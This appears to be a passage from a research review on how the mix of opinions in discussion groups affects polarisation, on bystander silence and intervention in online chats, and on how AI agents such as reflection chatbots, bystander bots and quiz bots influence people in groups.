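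Affective polarisation was also roughly 5 points higher after like-minded discussion than after mixed discussion, a difference of just under 0.25 standard deviations. In a separate survey by the same researchers, Conservatives who thought almost all their friends had voted Conservative scored over 20 points higher than those with an even mix of friends. But people choose their friends, so their friends' influence may explain only part of that difference.

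The effect on feelings was significant among Labour supporters but not among Conservatives. This is only weak evidence that the parties differed on the main measure, because the estimate for Labour was just slightly larger. The contrast was clearer on four other scales, which measured attachment to one's own side and hostility to the other. Labour supporters in like-minded groups scored well above those in mixed groups on these scales, while Conservatives showed no effect. Hobolt and colleagues found that differences in personality or strength of party loyalty could not explain this. They suggest that supporters of a party in opposition may have more need to think badly of the winners, but they call this speculation. Repeating the experiment after a change of government would test it.

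### Apart, together or both

The policy result is a difference between two kinds of group, so it does not show which of them moved. Suppose the difference was 1.2 points. Starting from a gap of 5.6, any of these outcomes would produce it:

| What happened | Party gap after like-minded discussion | Party gap after mixed discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Only like-minded groups moved apart | 6.8 | 5.6 |
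| Only mixed groups moved together | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Both moved equally | 6.2 | 5.0 |

Sunstein's account of like-minded groups can be right only if the top or bottom row is correct. If the middle row were correct, mixed groups would moderate people's opinions, but like-minded groups would do no harm.

Hobolt and colleagues report that affective polarisation rose by 1.97 points in like-minded groups and fell by 3.2 points in mixed ones, so feelings appear to have shifted in both kinds of group, and more in the mixed ones.

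The evidence for the fall in mixed groups is stronger than the evidence for the rise in like-minded groups. Both figures compare people's answers with their own earlier ones, so they include the effect of anything else that influenced everyone between the surveys. The film, for example, showed ministers presenting the plan in Parliament. If that annoyed people on both sides, it would explain some of the rise in like-minded groups, and the mixed discussions themselves would have caused a fall of more than 3.2 points.

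The significance tests for these changes also treat members of a group as independent. If the within-group correlation were only 0.1, a figure chosen here for illustration, the standard errors in groups of seven should be larger by a factor of

√(1 + 6 × 0.1) ≈ 1.26.

A result that barely reached p = 0.05 would then no longer be significant, but one at p = 0.01 still would be. The rise in like-minded groups was significant only at the 0.05 level, while the fall in mixed groups was significant at the 0.01 level.

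The participants were also two to three times as likely as the general population to discuss politics regularly with friends, and almost twice as likely to have a degree. Neither education nor political engagement significantly changed the effect, which makes it more likely that people less engaged in politics would respond similarly.

### Groups of three in a text chat

Li and colleagues' experiment provides evidence from text chat, although it mainly tested whether reflecting beforehand improves a discussion. The 1,173 American participants each read neutral information about one of three policies. These were ending federal funding for public broadcasters, letting local police use live facial recognition in public, and requiring some people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to work, study or do community service. Participants rated the policy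 from 1 to 7, then spent seven minutes reflecting with an AI chatbot, writing down their reflections alone or watching an unrelated video. They rated the policy again, discussed it for ten minutes in 391 groups of three without AI, and then gave a final rating.

In 88 groups, nobody's initial view opposed anybody else's. The average extremity of views in these one-sided groups rose during the discussion from 2.08 to 2.39 on a scale from 0 to 3. In the 303 two-sided groups, which had at least one supporter and one opponent, it rose only from 1.92 to 1.96, which was not statistically significant. The contrast is more striking because people in the one-sided groups started with more extreme views and so had less room to become more extreme.

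One-sided groups could include someone undecided. When an undecided person joins the majority, the group's average extremity rises even if nobody has hardened an existing view. In two-sided groups, people may have changed sides even though extremity stayed stable, because the measure ignores such changes. The result suggests that having an opponent in the chat kept people from becoming more extreme, but not that it made them more moderate.

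Li and colleagues randomly assigned people to a form of reflection, but not to one-sided or two-sided groups. They wanted every group to include a supporter and an opponent, but on two topics too few recruits held the less common view. If only 16 of 99 recruits are on one side, for example, at most 16 of the 33 groups can be two-sided, leaving at least 17 one-sided. In the study, 52.8 per cent of the groups on public broadcasting and 16.8 per cent of those on facial recognition were one-sided.

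The topic could therefore have caused some of the difference between the groups. Based on the percentages, about 66 of the 88 one-sided groups discussed public broadcasting, compared with about 59 of the 303 two-sided groups. Suppose discussing public broadcasting raised extremity by 0.4 in any group, and neither the other topics nor the mix of opinions had any effect. The average rise would then be 0.30 in one-sided groups and 0.08 in two-sided groups, which looks much like the actual result.

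After Li and colleagues adjusted for topic, starting opinion and demographic differences, a difference of 0.23 remained. This adjustment would remove all of the made-up effect above, but it can't account for unmeasured differences between people in one-sided and two-sided groups. The comparison also depends heavily on one topic, public broadcasting, and the researchers decided to make it only after seeing the data. The result is suggestive by itself, but more convincing alongside the English experiment, which assigned people to groups at random.

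### What AI-guided reflection changed

The chatbot was instructed to help people explain their opinion, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It was told not to persuade them, praise them or try to make them less extreme. People who reflected alone received the same questions in writing, so the experiment could show whether discussing the questions with the chatbot worked better than reflecting on them alone.

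Li and colleagues scored the group chats with the Discourse Quality Index, which measures how well participants justify their claims, respect other people's arguments and look for common ground. Groups whose members had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and about 62 per cent of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group. The chatbot groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected in writing, which did no better than the video groups.

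The benefit of reflecting with the chatbot, compared with the video, appeared mainly in two-sided groups, where it was 0.38 standard deviations, against only 0.04 in one-sided groups. The scoring rules may be partly responsible, because a message that answers no counterargument gets no credit on that part of the index, even if nobody has made one. The estimate for one-sided groups is also imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.27 to 0.32 points on the index, which includes the 0.27-point benefit found in two-sided groups. The experiment therefore shows a benefit where people disagreed, but it can't rule out an equal benefit where they agreed.

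Google's language model Gemma both ran the reflection conversations and scored the group chats. It might have given higher scores to phrases and habits of reasoning that participants had picked up from it. Scores from Gemini, another Google model, correlated closely with Gemma's at group level (0.88). Human raters scored a sample of 108 messages, and their total scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70 on the messages that both marked as relevant. The scores are therefore unlikely to be meaningless, but a slight bias could still matter because the effect is fairly small.

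Better discussions did not lead to larger changes of opinion. Before the group met, 30.1 per cent of people who talked to the chatbot changed their rating, compared with 17.4 per cent of those who watched the video. The chatbot users then changed their ratings less during the discussion, and over the whole experiment the average change was almost the same (0.73 and 0.79 points). The gap between the highest and lowest rating in a group narrowed in all three conditions, by 0.56 points after reflection with the chatbot, 0.45 after written reflection and 0.37 after the video. Li and colleagues tested each decrease separately, not the differences between them, so the larger decrease after the chatbot only suggests that it helped groups converge.

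There is also no good evidence that the chatbot could replace a real opponent. In one-sided groups, extremity rose by 0.24 after AI-guided reflection and by 0.36 after the video, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30).

### What the group talks about

Much of the research on political opponents starts from intergroup contact theory, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in 1954. It holds that meeting people from an opposing group reduces prejudice, particularly when everyone has equal status and works towards a common goal. Arguing about politics doesn't seem like a common goal, so the topic may matter as much as who is in the group.

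Matthew Levendusky and Dominik Stecula tested cross-party discussion in *We Need to Talk* (2021). According to The Fulcrum's *Reducing hostility with cross party conversations*, they brought together more than 500 Democrats and Republicans from the Philadelphia area in 2019, in person rather than online. They found that affective polarisation fell substantially in mixed groups, compared with both like-minded groups that discussed politics and a control group that discussed something non-political. A rise in the like-minded groups could not explain the difference from the control group, so the evidence that mixed discussion brought people together is clearer here than in the English experiment.

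But the mixed groups discussed articles about what the two parties agreed on, while the like-minded groups discussed articles about political polarisation. Hobolt and colleagues therefore treat the experiment as a test of mixed groups and a topic of agreement combined, and it does not show whether mixing the groups would have been enough without the change of topic.

According to Hobolt and colleagues' summary, Santoro and Broockman (2022) had people talk by video with a supporter of their own party or the other one, and varied the topic. Affective polarisation fell when opponents described their perfect day to each other, but there was no detectable effect when they discussed the strengths of their own party and the flaws of the other. Both conversations had the same mix, one person from each party, so the outcome depended on the topic.

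This appears to conflict with the English experiment, in which mixed groups became less hostile while arguing about immigration. One possible explanation is that people can disagree about an asylum policy without attacking each other's party, whereas asking them to list the other party's flaws encourages such attacks. Group size may also matter. In a pair, each person faces an opponent alone, but in a group of eight everyone has three allies and might feel less need to defend themselves. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

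Politically mixed discussion may also change feelings more easily than opinions. CIVICA's *Bridging the divide* describes an experiment in which talking to someone from the other party reduced affective polarisation and was as enjoyable as talking to someone from one's own party, but participants learned slightly less from it. According to persuasive arguments theory, they should have learned more, since an opponent is more likely to know arguments they haven't heard. The result can still fit the theory if people give those arguments less weight because of who makes them.

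The topic can also affect which way opinions move. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, average opinion moved by about a third of a point towards opposing both facial recognition and the Medicaid work requirement, but barely changed on public broadcasting. The direction did not depend on how people had reflected beforehand. On Medicaid, the researchers mixed supporters and opponents as planned, so a mixed group evidently does not have to settle halfway between its camps. Arguments against the requirement may have been more persuasive or less familiar. However, some of the movement may have been individuals giving way to a majority, since a mixed group of three often splits two to one. Everyone in the experiment took part in a discussion, so there is no measure of how far opinions would have drifted without one.

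### Who is on the other side

Two groups with the same balance of opinions can still put different pressure on their members. Wuestenenk, van Tubergen and Stark (2025), in *The influence of group membership on online expressions and polarization*, studied this with Dutch people of Turkish or Moroccan descent and members of the country's ethnic majority. The researchers randomly assigned participants to progressive, conservative or mixed online forum discussions about homosexuality and abortion, where the other users appeared to belong to either the ethnic minority or the majority.

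Ethnic minority participants who disagreed with what seemed to be a discussion among majority users were less likely to express their own opinion and more likely to express a different one. Majority participants who disagreed with a minority discussion spoke up more and stayed closer to their real opinions. According to the study record from the research programme SCOOP, the researchers had expected people to feel more pressure from their own ethnic group. The results for minority participants suggest that disagreeing with a more powerful group can be harder.

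These findings concern what people express, not whether they change their minds. If one side of a mixed chat feels less free to speak, other members would hear fewer of its arguments than expected for its size. A count of members' opinions could therefore make the discussion seem more mixed than it is.

The forum was very different from a live discussion, though. SCOOP's record lists 604 participants, who gave more than 4,000 likes and dislikes but wrote only 180 comments. In a related experiment, described in *How Do Personal Opinions Relate to Online Expressions?* (2024), the team uploaded all the posts beforehand, and participants could not see one another's reactions. Disliking a stranger's post is much easier than contradicting someone who can answer at once. Minority members might feel more pressure in a live chat, but a sympathetic reply could also relieve it.

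### Heated and moderate talk among AI agents

Opinions in a group differ in which side they support, how extreme they are and how people express them. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) used AI agents to vary these features. Each of 122 participants spent ten minutes alone on an imitation of the social network X, reading what 30 agents had written about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need.

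In the polarised version, the agents held views near the two extremes and wrote emotionally, with little sign of doubt. In the moderate version, they held views near the middle and admitted uncertainty. Donkers and Ziegler separately varied the balance of the posts participants saw, so that 30, 50 or 70 per cent supported a basic income.

On five-point scales, participants rated the polarised discussion as much more emotional than the moderate one (3.58 against 2.44) and saw fewer expressions of uncertainty in it (2.07 against 2.90). These ratings mainly confirm that the agents wrote as instructed. The effect on participants' own behaviour is more informative. They wrote an average of 0.28 comments in the polarised version and 0.77 in the moderate one. If heated discussion also discourages people with moderate views from contributing to a live group, the remaining messages will make the group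 seem more divided than it is.

Neither the tone nor the balance of posts had a significant effect on participants' opinions. The largest average change, −0.41 points, was among people who saw polarised posts that were mostly against a basic income. In the other five conditions, the average change was between −0.02 and −0.10. Each condition had only about 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The larger change deserves another test, and the lack of a significant effect does not show that balance is unimportant.

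The agents had also written everything in advance, so participants who commented got no reply. The experiment therefore shows how people react to reading a polarised discussion, which is only part of being in one. It had no control group that read nothing, so it can't show whether the moderate version affected anyone's opinion.

### Separating the mix from the topic and the rules

The English experiment gives the best estimate among these studies of the effect of the mix of opinions alone, because its like-minded and mixed groups discussed the same policy in the same way. It supports the view that discussion in mixed groups leaves people closer together, in both opinions and feelings, than discussion in like-minded groups. Whether people end up closer than they started seems to depend on other things as well. The Finnish groups also discussed immigration, but under rules, and their like-minded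 opponents of immigration did not harden their views. The rules might explain the difference, but the two experiments took place in different countries and almost a decade apart.

Mixed groups can also be split in different proportions. The English mixed groups were evenly split, while many of the American two-sided groups must have had one person facing two opponents. Asch's experiments suggest that disagreeing with a majority is much harder alone than with a single ally. A group of six with one dissenter might therefore behave more like a unanimous group than like one split three against three.

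A better experiment would vary the mix of opinions, the topic and the discussion rules independently. Researchers would first ask recruits about several topics, then select equal numbers of supporters and opponents for each. They would randomly place them in unanimous groups, groups with one dissenter or evenly split groups, with or without rules about listening and giving reasons. Other people would only fill in the surveys, and comparing them with the groups would help show whether discussion had moved the groups apart, together or both. *The role of topic choice in cross-partisan conversations* describes a large experiment that already does part of this by varying how political the topics are and how much people disagree about them.

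If the mix decides the outcome, the difference between unanimous and evenly split groups should be about the same for every topic and set of rules. If rules matter more, the difference should shrink once groups have to follow them, because unanimous groups would no longer become more extreme. Detecting such a change takes far more data than detecting the difference itself. Researchers need about 350 groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two kinds of group, but about 1,400 for the same chance of detecting that rules reduce that difference by 0.3 standard deviations. In groups of six, that is about 8,400 people. Li and colleagues paid each participant roughly $10 for a half-hour session, and at that rate the payments would total about $84,000.

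## What silent onlookers and those who speak up do to a discussion

A group split evenly between supporters and opponents can still seem one-sided if only the supporters write. Members who see what happens in a discussion, and can speak up or stay silent, are called bystanders. Their choice matters most when one member insults another, because the target and others may take silence for approval. When psychologists first studied why bystanders hold back, they looked at emergencies.

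### The bystander effect

In 1964, a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched without calling the police. The report was wrong, but it prompted an experiment on why witnesses might do nothing. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students discuss the problems of college life over an intercom, each alone in a room. The other voices each student heard were recordings. In one, a young man mentioned that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, begged for help, choked and went quiet.

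Some students believed that only they could hear him, while others believed that one or four other people were also listening. Only one microphone worked at a time, so a student could not find out what the other listeners were doing.

| Listeners, including the student | Students who reported the seizure before his microphone cut out | Average response time | Chance that at least one listener would report it |
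|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column comes from a formula that Darley and Latané used to work out the victim's prospects. If each of n listeners has a chance p of helping, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With five listeners, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵ = 0.84. Each student was much less likely to help when others were listening, but the larger number of potential helpers made up for it. As Philpot (2020) points out, knowing that individuals help less often does not settle whether anyone helps. The victim did lose time, however. After 45 seconds, about half of the students who thought they were alone had gone for help, but none of those who believed four others were listening had done so. In a live chat, the conversation may have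 moved on by then. The percentages are rough, since 31 per cent is 4 students out of 13.

Darley and Latané attributed the result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act when others could act instead. The students who did nothing were not indifferent, and many had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right. Students who knew others were listening said this had not affected them, so people's own explanations for staying silent may be unreliable.

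EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* outlines the five steps to helping that Latané and Darley later described. A person has to notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, accept responsibility, know what to do, and then do it. Suppose someone in a project chat mocks a colleague's accent. One member is reading another window and misses it. Another takes it for a joke between friends, and a third expects the manager to deal with it. A fourth can't think of a reply that wouldn't make things worse, and a fifth types an objection but deletes it. If a person had an 80 per cent chance of getting past each step, the chance of speaking up would be about 33 per cent (0.8⁵).

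The intercom experiment mainly concerned responsibility, because students could not see that the others were doing nothing. In a chat, everyone can see that nobody has objected, and through the pluralistic ignorance described earlier, that silence may make the remark seem more acceptable. A chat could therefore discourage people from objecting both by making them feel less responsible and by changing how they interpret the remark.

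Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 people. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. At that size, if half of people would help when alone, about 36 per cent would help when others are present. The effect was weaker when the situation was dangerous, when the perpetrator was present and when the bystanders were not strangers. Fischer and colleagues think people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and find it more upsetting.

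The British Psychological Society describes an earlier experiment by Fischer and three colleagues in which participants saw a man on a screen become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50 per cent of those watching alone went to help her, but only 6 per cent of those sitting with someone who refused to get involved. When he was large, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

It is hard to predict from this how strong the effect should be in a chat. An insult is rarely dangerous, and the effect was stronger when the other bystanders were only virtually present, which suggests that people will hold back. But the person who wrote the insult is there, and the members may know each other, which could make them more likely to speak up.

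Patrick Markey tested the bystander effect in live chat in *Bystander intervention in computer-mediated communication* (2000). In about 400 Yahoo chat groups, with some 4,800 people in total, a user asked how to look at someone's profile. The more people were present, the longer it took to get an answer. When the user asked one person by screen name, help came faster and the number of people present no longer affected the wait.

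Addressing someone by name makes it clear who should answer, which fits diffusion of responsibility. But people also tend to notice their own name, whereas an ordinary question soon scrolls off the screen in a busy chat, so some of the delay may have come from people not seeing it. Markey used existing chat groups rather than assigning people to larger or smaller ones, so the larger groups may have differed in other ways. The request was also trivial, and nobody risked an argument by answering it.

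### Who speaks and who stays silent

Members of an online discussion usually have to decide whether to say what they think, not whether to rescue someone. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, followed 520 Americans from the moment they joined a new community, which let the researchers also study people who never wrote anything. They randomly assigned the participants to six private discussion rooms on Reddit, with an average of 87 members each, and introduced 20 political issues over four weeks in the summer of 2024. Members could reply at any time, so the discussions were not strictly live.

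A total of 331 people wrote 5,819 comments, an average of about 17 each, and the most active wrote 114. The other 189 wrote none. Oswald and colleagues compared the active members with those who stayed silent but answered the weekly surveys. Age, gender and education did not significantly predict who stayed silent. But silent members were more likely to find the discussion toxic (rude or hostile) and to see the group as polarised, disrespectful and poorly informed.

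Among people who did write, those who shared this low opinion of the discussion wrote the most. Heavy commenters were also more likely to be men and were more interested in politics. People who thought their views were far from the group's wrote more, which is the opposite of what the spiral of silence predicts. Oswald and colleagues conclude that hostility keeps many people from writing a first comment but may motivate a minority who are less sensitive to it.

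That conclusion is plausible, but the direction of causation is uncertain. Someone who writes a hundred comments will receive more hostile replies, and so may find the room toxic. Someone who has stayed silent may call it unpleasant to justify not taking part. A software measure of each room's toxicity also predicted participation in the expected way, but this is weak support because there were only six rooms. The software measure correlated at only 0.15 with members' own impressions, so people evidently saw the same discussions very differently.

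The researchers paid members of two rooms $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment, up to $40. In two others, they reminded members to stay civil and used Reddit's spam filter, and in the last two they did none of these things. Payment spread the comments more evenly across members, though participation remained very unequal. The civility reminders had no detectable effect on participation or toxicity. The comments were already mild, averaging 0.11 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers did not punish anyone for breaking the rules, so this result does not show that moderation is useless.

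Each condition had only two rooms, so one unusual room could distort half of that condition's results. If the within-group correlation were just 0.05 (an illustrative figure), the 520 participants would provide as much information as about 98 independent people. The experiment could therefore have missed moderate effects.

Approval from other members may also encourage people to write. Those whose earlier comments had received more upvotes than downvotes were more likely to comment again the next day, but this comparison was not randomised, and people who write popular comments may be keener to begin with. Some participants said they had nothing to add or felt intimidated by how sophisticated the discussion was. *Personal Narratives Empower Politically Disinclined Individuals to Engage in Political Discussions* (2025) found that people who usually avoid politics take part more where others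 tell personal stories, which suggests that such stories could help. People can describe their own hospital bills without knowing about health policy, but the link may also arise because people who avoid politics prefer topics that invite stories.

### How silence changes what a room seems to think

Readers can only judge a group's opinion from what its members write. Suppose ten people hold views on a scale from 1 to 7, with two at 1, two at 7 and six at 4. Their average extremity, measured as distance from the midpoint of 4, is 1.2. If the four people at the ends write ten messages each and the others write one each, the average extremity of the messages is 2.6, and a reader would see two opposing camps in a group that is mostly undecided. If only the two people at 7 write ten messages each and everyone else writes one, the average position across messages is 5.9, so the group seems strongly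 in favour although its members' average is 4.

Oswald and colleagues cite earlier research finding that the most active social media users hold more extreme opinions than the general population. Their own rooms are a poor test of this because most members were liberal and agreed on many of the issues. They found no notable difference between active and silent members in how their political opinions changed. Across all the rooms, members moved slightly to the left, the side most of them already favoured, and their affective polarisation fell. The discussions may not have caused either change, because the study had no comparison group without discussion and the first presidential debate between Biden and Trump took place in the third week.

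A few comments can influence the many people who only read. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, advertised posts by an American racial justice organisation to about a million Facebook users. They randomly varied whether people saw a post with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each. All the comments came from real users, and the researchers hid any new ones. Compared with no comments, two opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43 per cent and clicks to the organisation's website by 15 per cent. Supportive comments had little effect.

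More reactions do not mean more support. In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and reduced their donations to the organisation by 7.2 per cent. Comments from two strangers can therefore change what silent readers think and do. It is less clear whether readers mistook the comments for majority opinion. Donati and Song think that opposing comments stand out and draw attention away from the post, and the comments may also have contained arguments that some readers found convincing. In a live group, other members could have answered those arguments at once.

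### Speaking up against abuse

If people stay silent because others do, they should speak up more where members visibly support one another. *Pay it Forward?* (Obermaier and Schmid, 2026) tested this with 970 people on an imitation social media platform. The Bavarian research institute bidt describes the set-up in *Moral courage on social media platforms*. German users thought they were trying out a new platform called Daily.dot for two days, but all the other accounts belonged to the researchers. On one version, 80 per cent of comments offered help, information or comfort, while on the other, 80 per cent refused support. Each day, participants also saw an abusive comment about either politicians or people with a migration background.

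This experiment recorded what people did, whereas many earlier studies had asked what they would do. Participants noticed whether the platform was supportive, but this had no direct effect on whether they intervened. Obermaier and Schmid did find an indirect effect. People on the supportive platform were more likely to think that others expected them to help, those who thought so felt more responsible, and those who felt responsible intervened more. The evidence for the first link is solid because the researchers randomly assigned people to platforms. The evidence for the later links is weaker because people who are generally more helpful may both feel more responsible and intervene more.

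The target of the abuse had a clearer effect. Participants did less to defend politicians than to defend people with a migration background, because they found the abuse of politicians less threatening and felt less responsible for stopping it. These judgments correspond to the second and third of Latané and Darley's steps.

Strangers on a new platform may not care much about its norms. *Should I Speak or Should I Go?* (Josupeit, 2026) asked 1,090 German speakers to imagine that someone had posted a racist meme in a private group chat. The group consisted of either close friends or people they barely knew, and all, half or none of the other members had commented. People imagining close friends were more willing to comment and less willing to leave the group. How many other members had commented did not significantly affect willingness to comment. The sample was about twice the size Josupeit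 had calculated was necessary, so a sizeable effect would probably have shown up.

The result for close friends agrees with Fischer and colleagues' finding that the bystander effect is weaker when bystanders are not strangers. It also gives some reason to doubt that people are more likely to hide their disagreement from those they are close to. People have more to lose in an argument with a friend, but also more reason to care what the friend posts. However, stated intentions are a weak guide to behaviour. Imagining that nobody has replied is easier than watching a chat stay silent for several minutes, and people may like to think they would stand up to a friend.

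Neither experiment showed much direct effect of other people's behaviour. This is surprising given Asch's results, but Asch tested whether people would openly contradict a unanimous group, while these experiments tested whether people imitate a general pattern of commenting. Neither experiment tested whether people feel less responsible when more bystanders are present.

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Attention*, looked more closely at what happens before people speak up. They built an imitation of Instagram on which AI agents played bullies, victims and other bystanders, and watched 34 people aged 18 to 34 use it. The agents responded to what participants did. In one scenario, an agent playing a student had posted an embarrassing photo of a friend without meaning harm. The agent deleted the photo if a participant explained why this was harmful but accepted that it was unintentional,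 and posted another if the participant accused it of bullying.

Some participants scrolled past the bullying, and some confused the victim with the bully for up to half an hour, even while exchanging messages with them. Others noticed it but thought mainly about themselves, for example that they don't usually comment on such things. Once they began to think about the people involved, they nearly always messaged the victim privately before writing to the bully. They commented publicly only after they began to think about everyone else reading. One participant explained that "public comment is about norm-setting". Everyone who reached this point spoke up tactfully without being told what to say.

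The order of these changes was the same for every participant, which suggests that the early steps matter more than people who teach clever replies would assume. But Yang and colleagues changed the simulation twice to help people past the points where they got stuck, and they had no control group. They therefore rely more on where participants stopped than on what helped them continue. They reason that an obstacle in a harmless simulation would probably be at least as great in real life. This holds for fear of retaliation, but less clearly for inattention, since people may pay more attention when they know the victim.

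### AI agents that answer abuse

A program can get past the first three steps automatically, because it checks every message and its operators can decide in advance what counts as abuse and that it should respond. Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, tried this on Reddit between November 2019 and April 2020. Their software detected personal insults and answered some with one of 35 replies the researchers had written. Some replies thanked people for their views while asking for civility, and others told them to stop, apologised for the tense mood or contained a humorous picture. The accounts had ordinary usernames and a history of harmless comments, so people had no obvious sign that a bot was replying.

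The researchers randomly assigned 2,955 of 26,298 users who had posted insults to receive a reply. They conclude that automated replies can reduce insults, but their results show no general reduction. Users who received a reply were as likely as the others to post an insult in the following week. Users who received no reply posted an average of 1.14 insults, while the averages for the seven kinds of reply ranged from 1.17 to 1.28.

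The main positive result concerns people who insult others often. In the researchers' statistical model, a reply multiplies the expected number of insults in the next week by

1.064 × 0.987ˣ,

where x is the percentage of the user's comments in the previous month that were insults. For someone who had posted none, this means about 6 per cent more insults, and for someone at 10 per cent, about 7 per cent fewer. The two effects balance at just under 5 per cent. Even among frequent insulters, insults did not become a smaller share of all comments, so these users may only have written less. The researchers recommend replies that express appreciation, but with seven kinds of reply and several measures, at least one was likely to look effective by chance.

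Hemphill and colleagues measured the effect on the people who posted insults, not on other readers. In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied those readers. Their 52 participants in China, aged 18 to 27, opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent when they saw it. On an imitation of the discussion site Zhihu, each participant read eight hateful posts about groups such as nurses or Koreans. After each post, they saw a reply from Civilbot, a bot labelled as belonging to the platform. Before and after seeing the reply, they rated how confident they felt about answering such posts and how willing they were to join in.

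Both ratings rose only modestly on average. Interviews suggested that this average combined effects in opposite directions, which depended partly on how well people thought the bot had done.

| Opinion of the bot's reply | Reason to speak up | Reason to stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Good | It provides an argument to build on | Someone has already answered |
| Poor | Somebody needs to correct it | If even the AI fails, I would too |

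Opposite effects on different people can nearly cancel out in the average. If 40 per cent of people became one point more willing to speak and 30 per cent became one point less willing, the average would rise by only 0.1 points, even though 70 per cent had changed. Wang and colleagues think confident people are more likely to step in after a poor reply, while less confident people withdraw.

Many participants who felt relieved of the duty to answer still wanted to like the bot's reply. Liking it let them show disapproval of the hate without starting an argument, and enough likes could correct a false impression that the group tolerated it. But participants found some of the bot's words hollow. They rated replies based on facts and reasoning above emotional ones, and one said of the bot's expressions of solidarity, "I don't care who it stands with; it's just typing words."

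The experiment can't show whether a human reply would have worked better, because every reply came from Civilbot. It also had no condition without a reply, so part of the small rise may have come from participants answering the same questions twice. Participants could post comments, but no real person would have replied to them.

### Encouragement or relief from duty

People may feel less responsible when an AI agent is able to act, even before it has done anything. Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, describes two online experiments by Anh Le, Thomas Burke and Andrew Bayliss. Participants had to press a key to stop a growing shape before it made them lose many points. They played either alone or with Bobby, a smiling artificial partner that could also stop the shape.

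In the first experiment, 123 people rated their control over the outcome lower when they played with Bobby than when they played alone. The second, with 102 people, found the same and added a condition in which Bobby could only watch. In that condition, people felt as much in control as when they played alone. This suggests that an agent reduces people's sense of control only when it can step in. If the same applies to group chats, an AI facilitator that can respond to insults may make members feel less responsible, while one that only takes notes would not.

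This result may not apply to chats, because feeling in control of a shape on a screen is different from feeling obliged to defend a colleague. An indirect measure also gave the opposite result. When Bobby could act, people perceived less time between their action and its result, which researchers usually interpret as a stronger sense of having caused the result. The experiments had no human partner, so they do not show whether people hand over more or less responsibility to a machine than to another person.

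If a bot relieves people of the duty to speak up, whether that matters depends on what speaking up is meant to achieve. If the aim is for every insult to get an answer, a reliable bot may do better than a group of hesitant people. If the target needs to know that other members are on their side, a bot's reply is a poor substitute. Suppose each of five bystanders has a 31 per cent chance of objecting, as in the intercom experiment, and a bot reduces this to 20 per cent. The chance that at least one person objects falls from 84 to 67 per cent. Every target would get an answer, but in a third of cases it would come only from the bot. If the bot instead raised each person's chance to 40 per cent, at least one person would object 92 per cent of the time.

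Existing evidence does not show which of these is more likely. A field experiment like the one by Hemphill and colleagues could help if researchers randomly assigned whole threads to receive a bot's reply and counted how many other users objected to the insult. They would have to label the bot in only some threads, because people may also feel less need to step in after a reply that seems to come from a human.

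A live chat experiment could separate the possible causes. One real participant would join several scripted members, one of whom would insult another scripted member, so that no real person was the target. In some groups, no scripted member would respond. In others, a member labelled as either human or AI would post the same reply. Two more conditions would include a silent AI agent, introduced either as able to intervene or as only taking notes. The experiment would need about 240 participants per condition, or 1,200 in all, to have the customary 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 31 per cent rate of speaking up from a 20 per cent rate.

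If a good reply encourages people by example, more of them should object after the AI's reply than when nobody responds, but fewer should if the reply makes them feel they no longer need to. Comparing the AI's reply with the identical human one would show whether the label matters, and comparing the two silent agents would test whether people wait for an agent that could act. Adding a second insult after the agent had left the chat would show whether people had learned from its example or come to rely on it.

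## Do people yield to a majority of AI agents?

Several AI agents can join a discussion and outnumber its human members. People who chatted with three AI coworkers leaned towards the agents' politics, but they may have been persuaded by the agents' arguments rather than their number. To test whether people yield to the majority itself, researchers can have the agents show their answers without giving reasons.

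### Bots that only show their answers

*Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) describes an experiment run at Heidelberg University in the summer of 2022. The 72 participants, most of them students, first answered 23 general-knowledge questions and rated six statements about economic policy on their own. The experimenters then told them they would play a quiz with three bots, and the participants went through the same questions and statements again, seeing the bots' answers first. The bots had nicknames and computer-generated faces, but they followed a simple script and could not converse. Their answers were unanimous on 20 of the general-knowledge questions and all six policy statements.

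The study measures conformity on factual questions as

a/A − b/B,

where A is the number of questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the bots', and a is how often the participant then switched to the bots' answer. B is the number on which the first answer already matched the bots', and b is how often the participant then abandoned it. Someone who switched to the bots on 7 of 10 questions and away from them on 1 of 10 would score 70 − 10 = 60 per cent. The average was 63.4 per cent.

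For the policy statements, the index is the fraction of the distance to the bots' position that the participant moved:

(second answer − first answer) / (bots' answer − first answer).

If someone first answered 4 on a five-point scale, saw the bots answer 2 and then chose 3.5, the index would be 25 per cent. The study calculates the index from each person's overall score on the six statements, and the average was 22.9 per cent.

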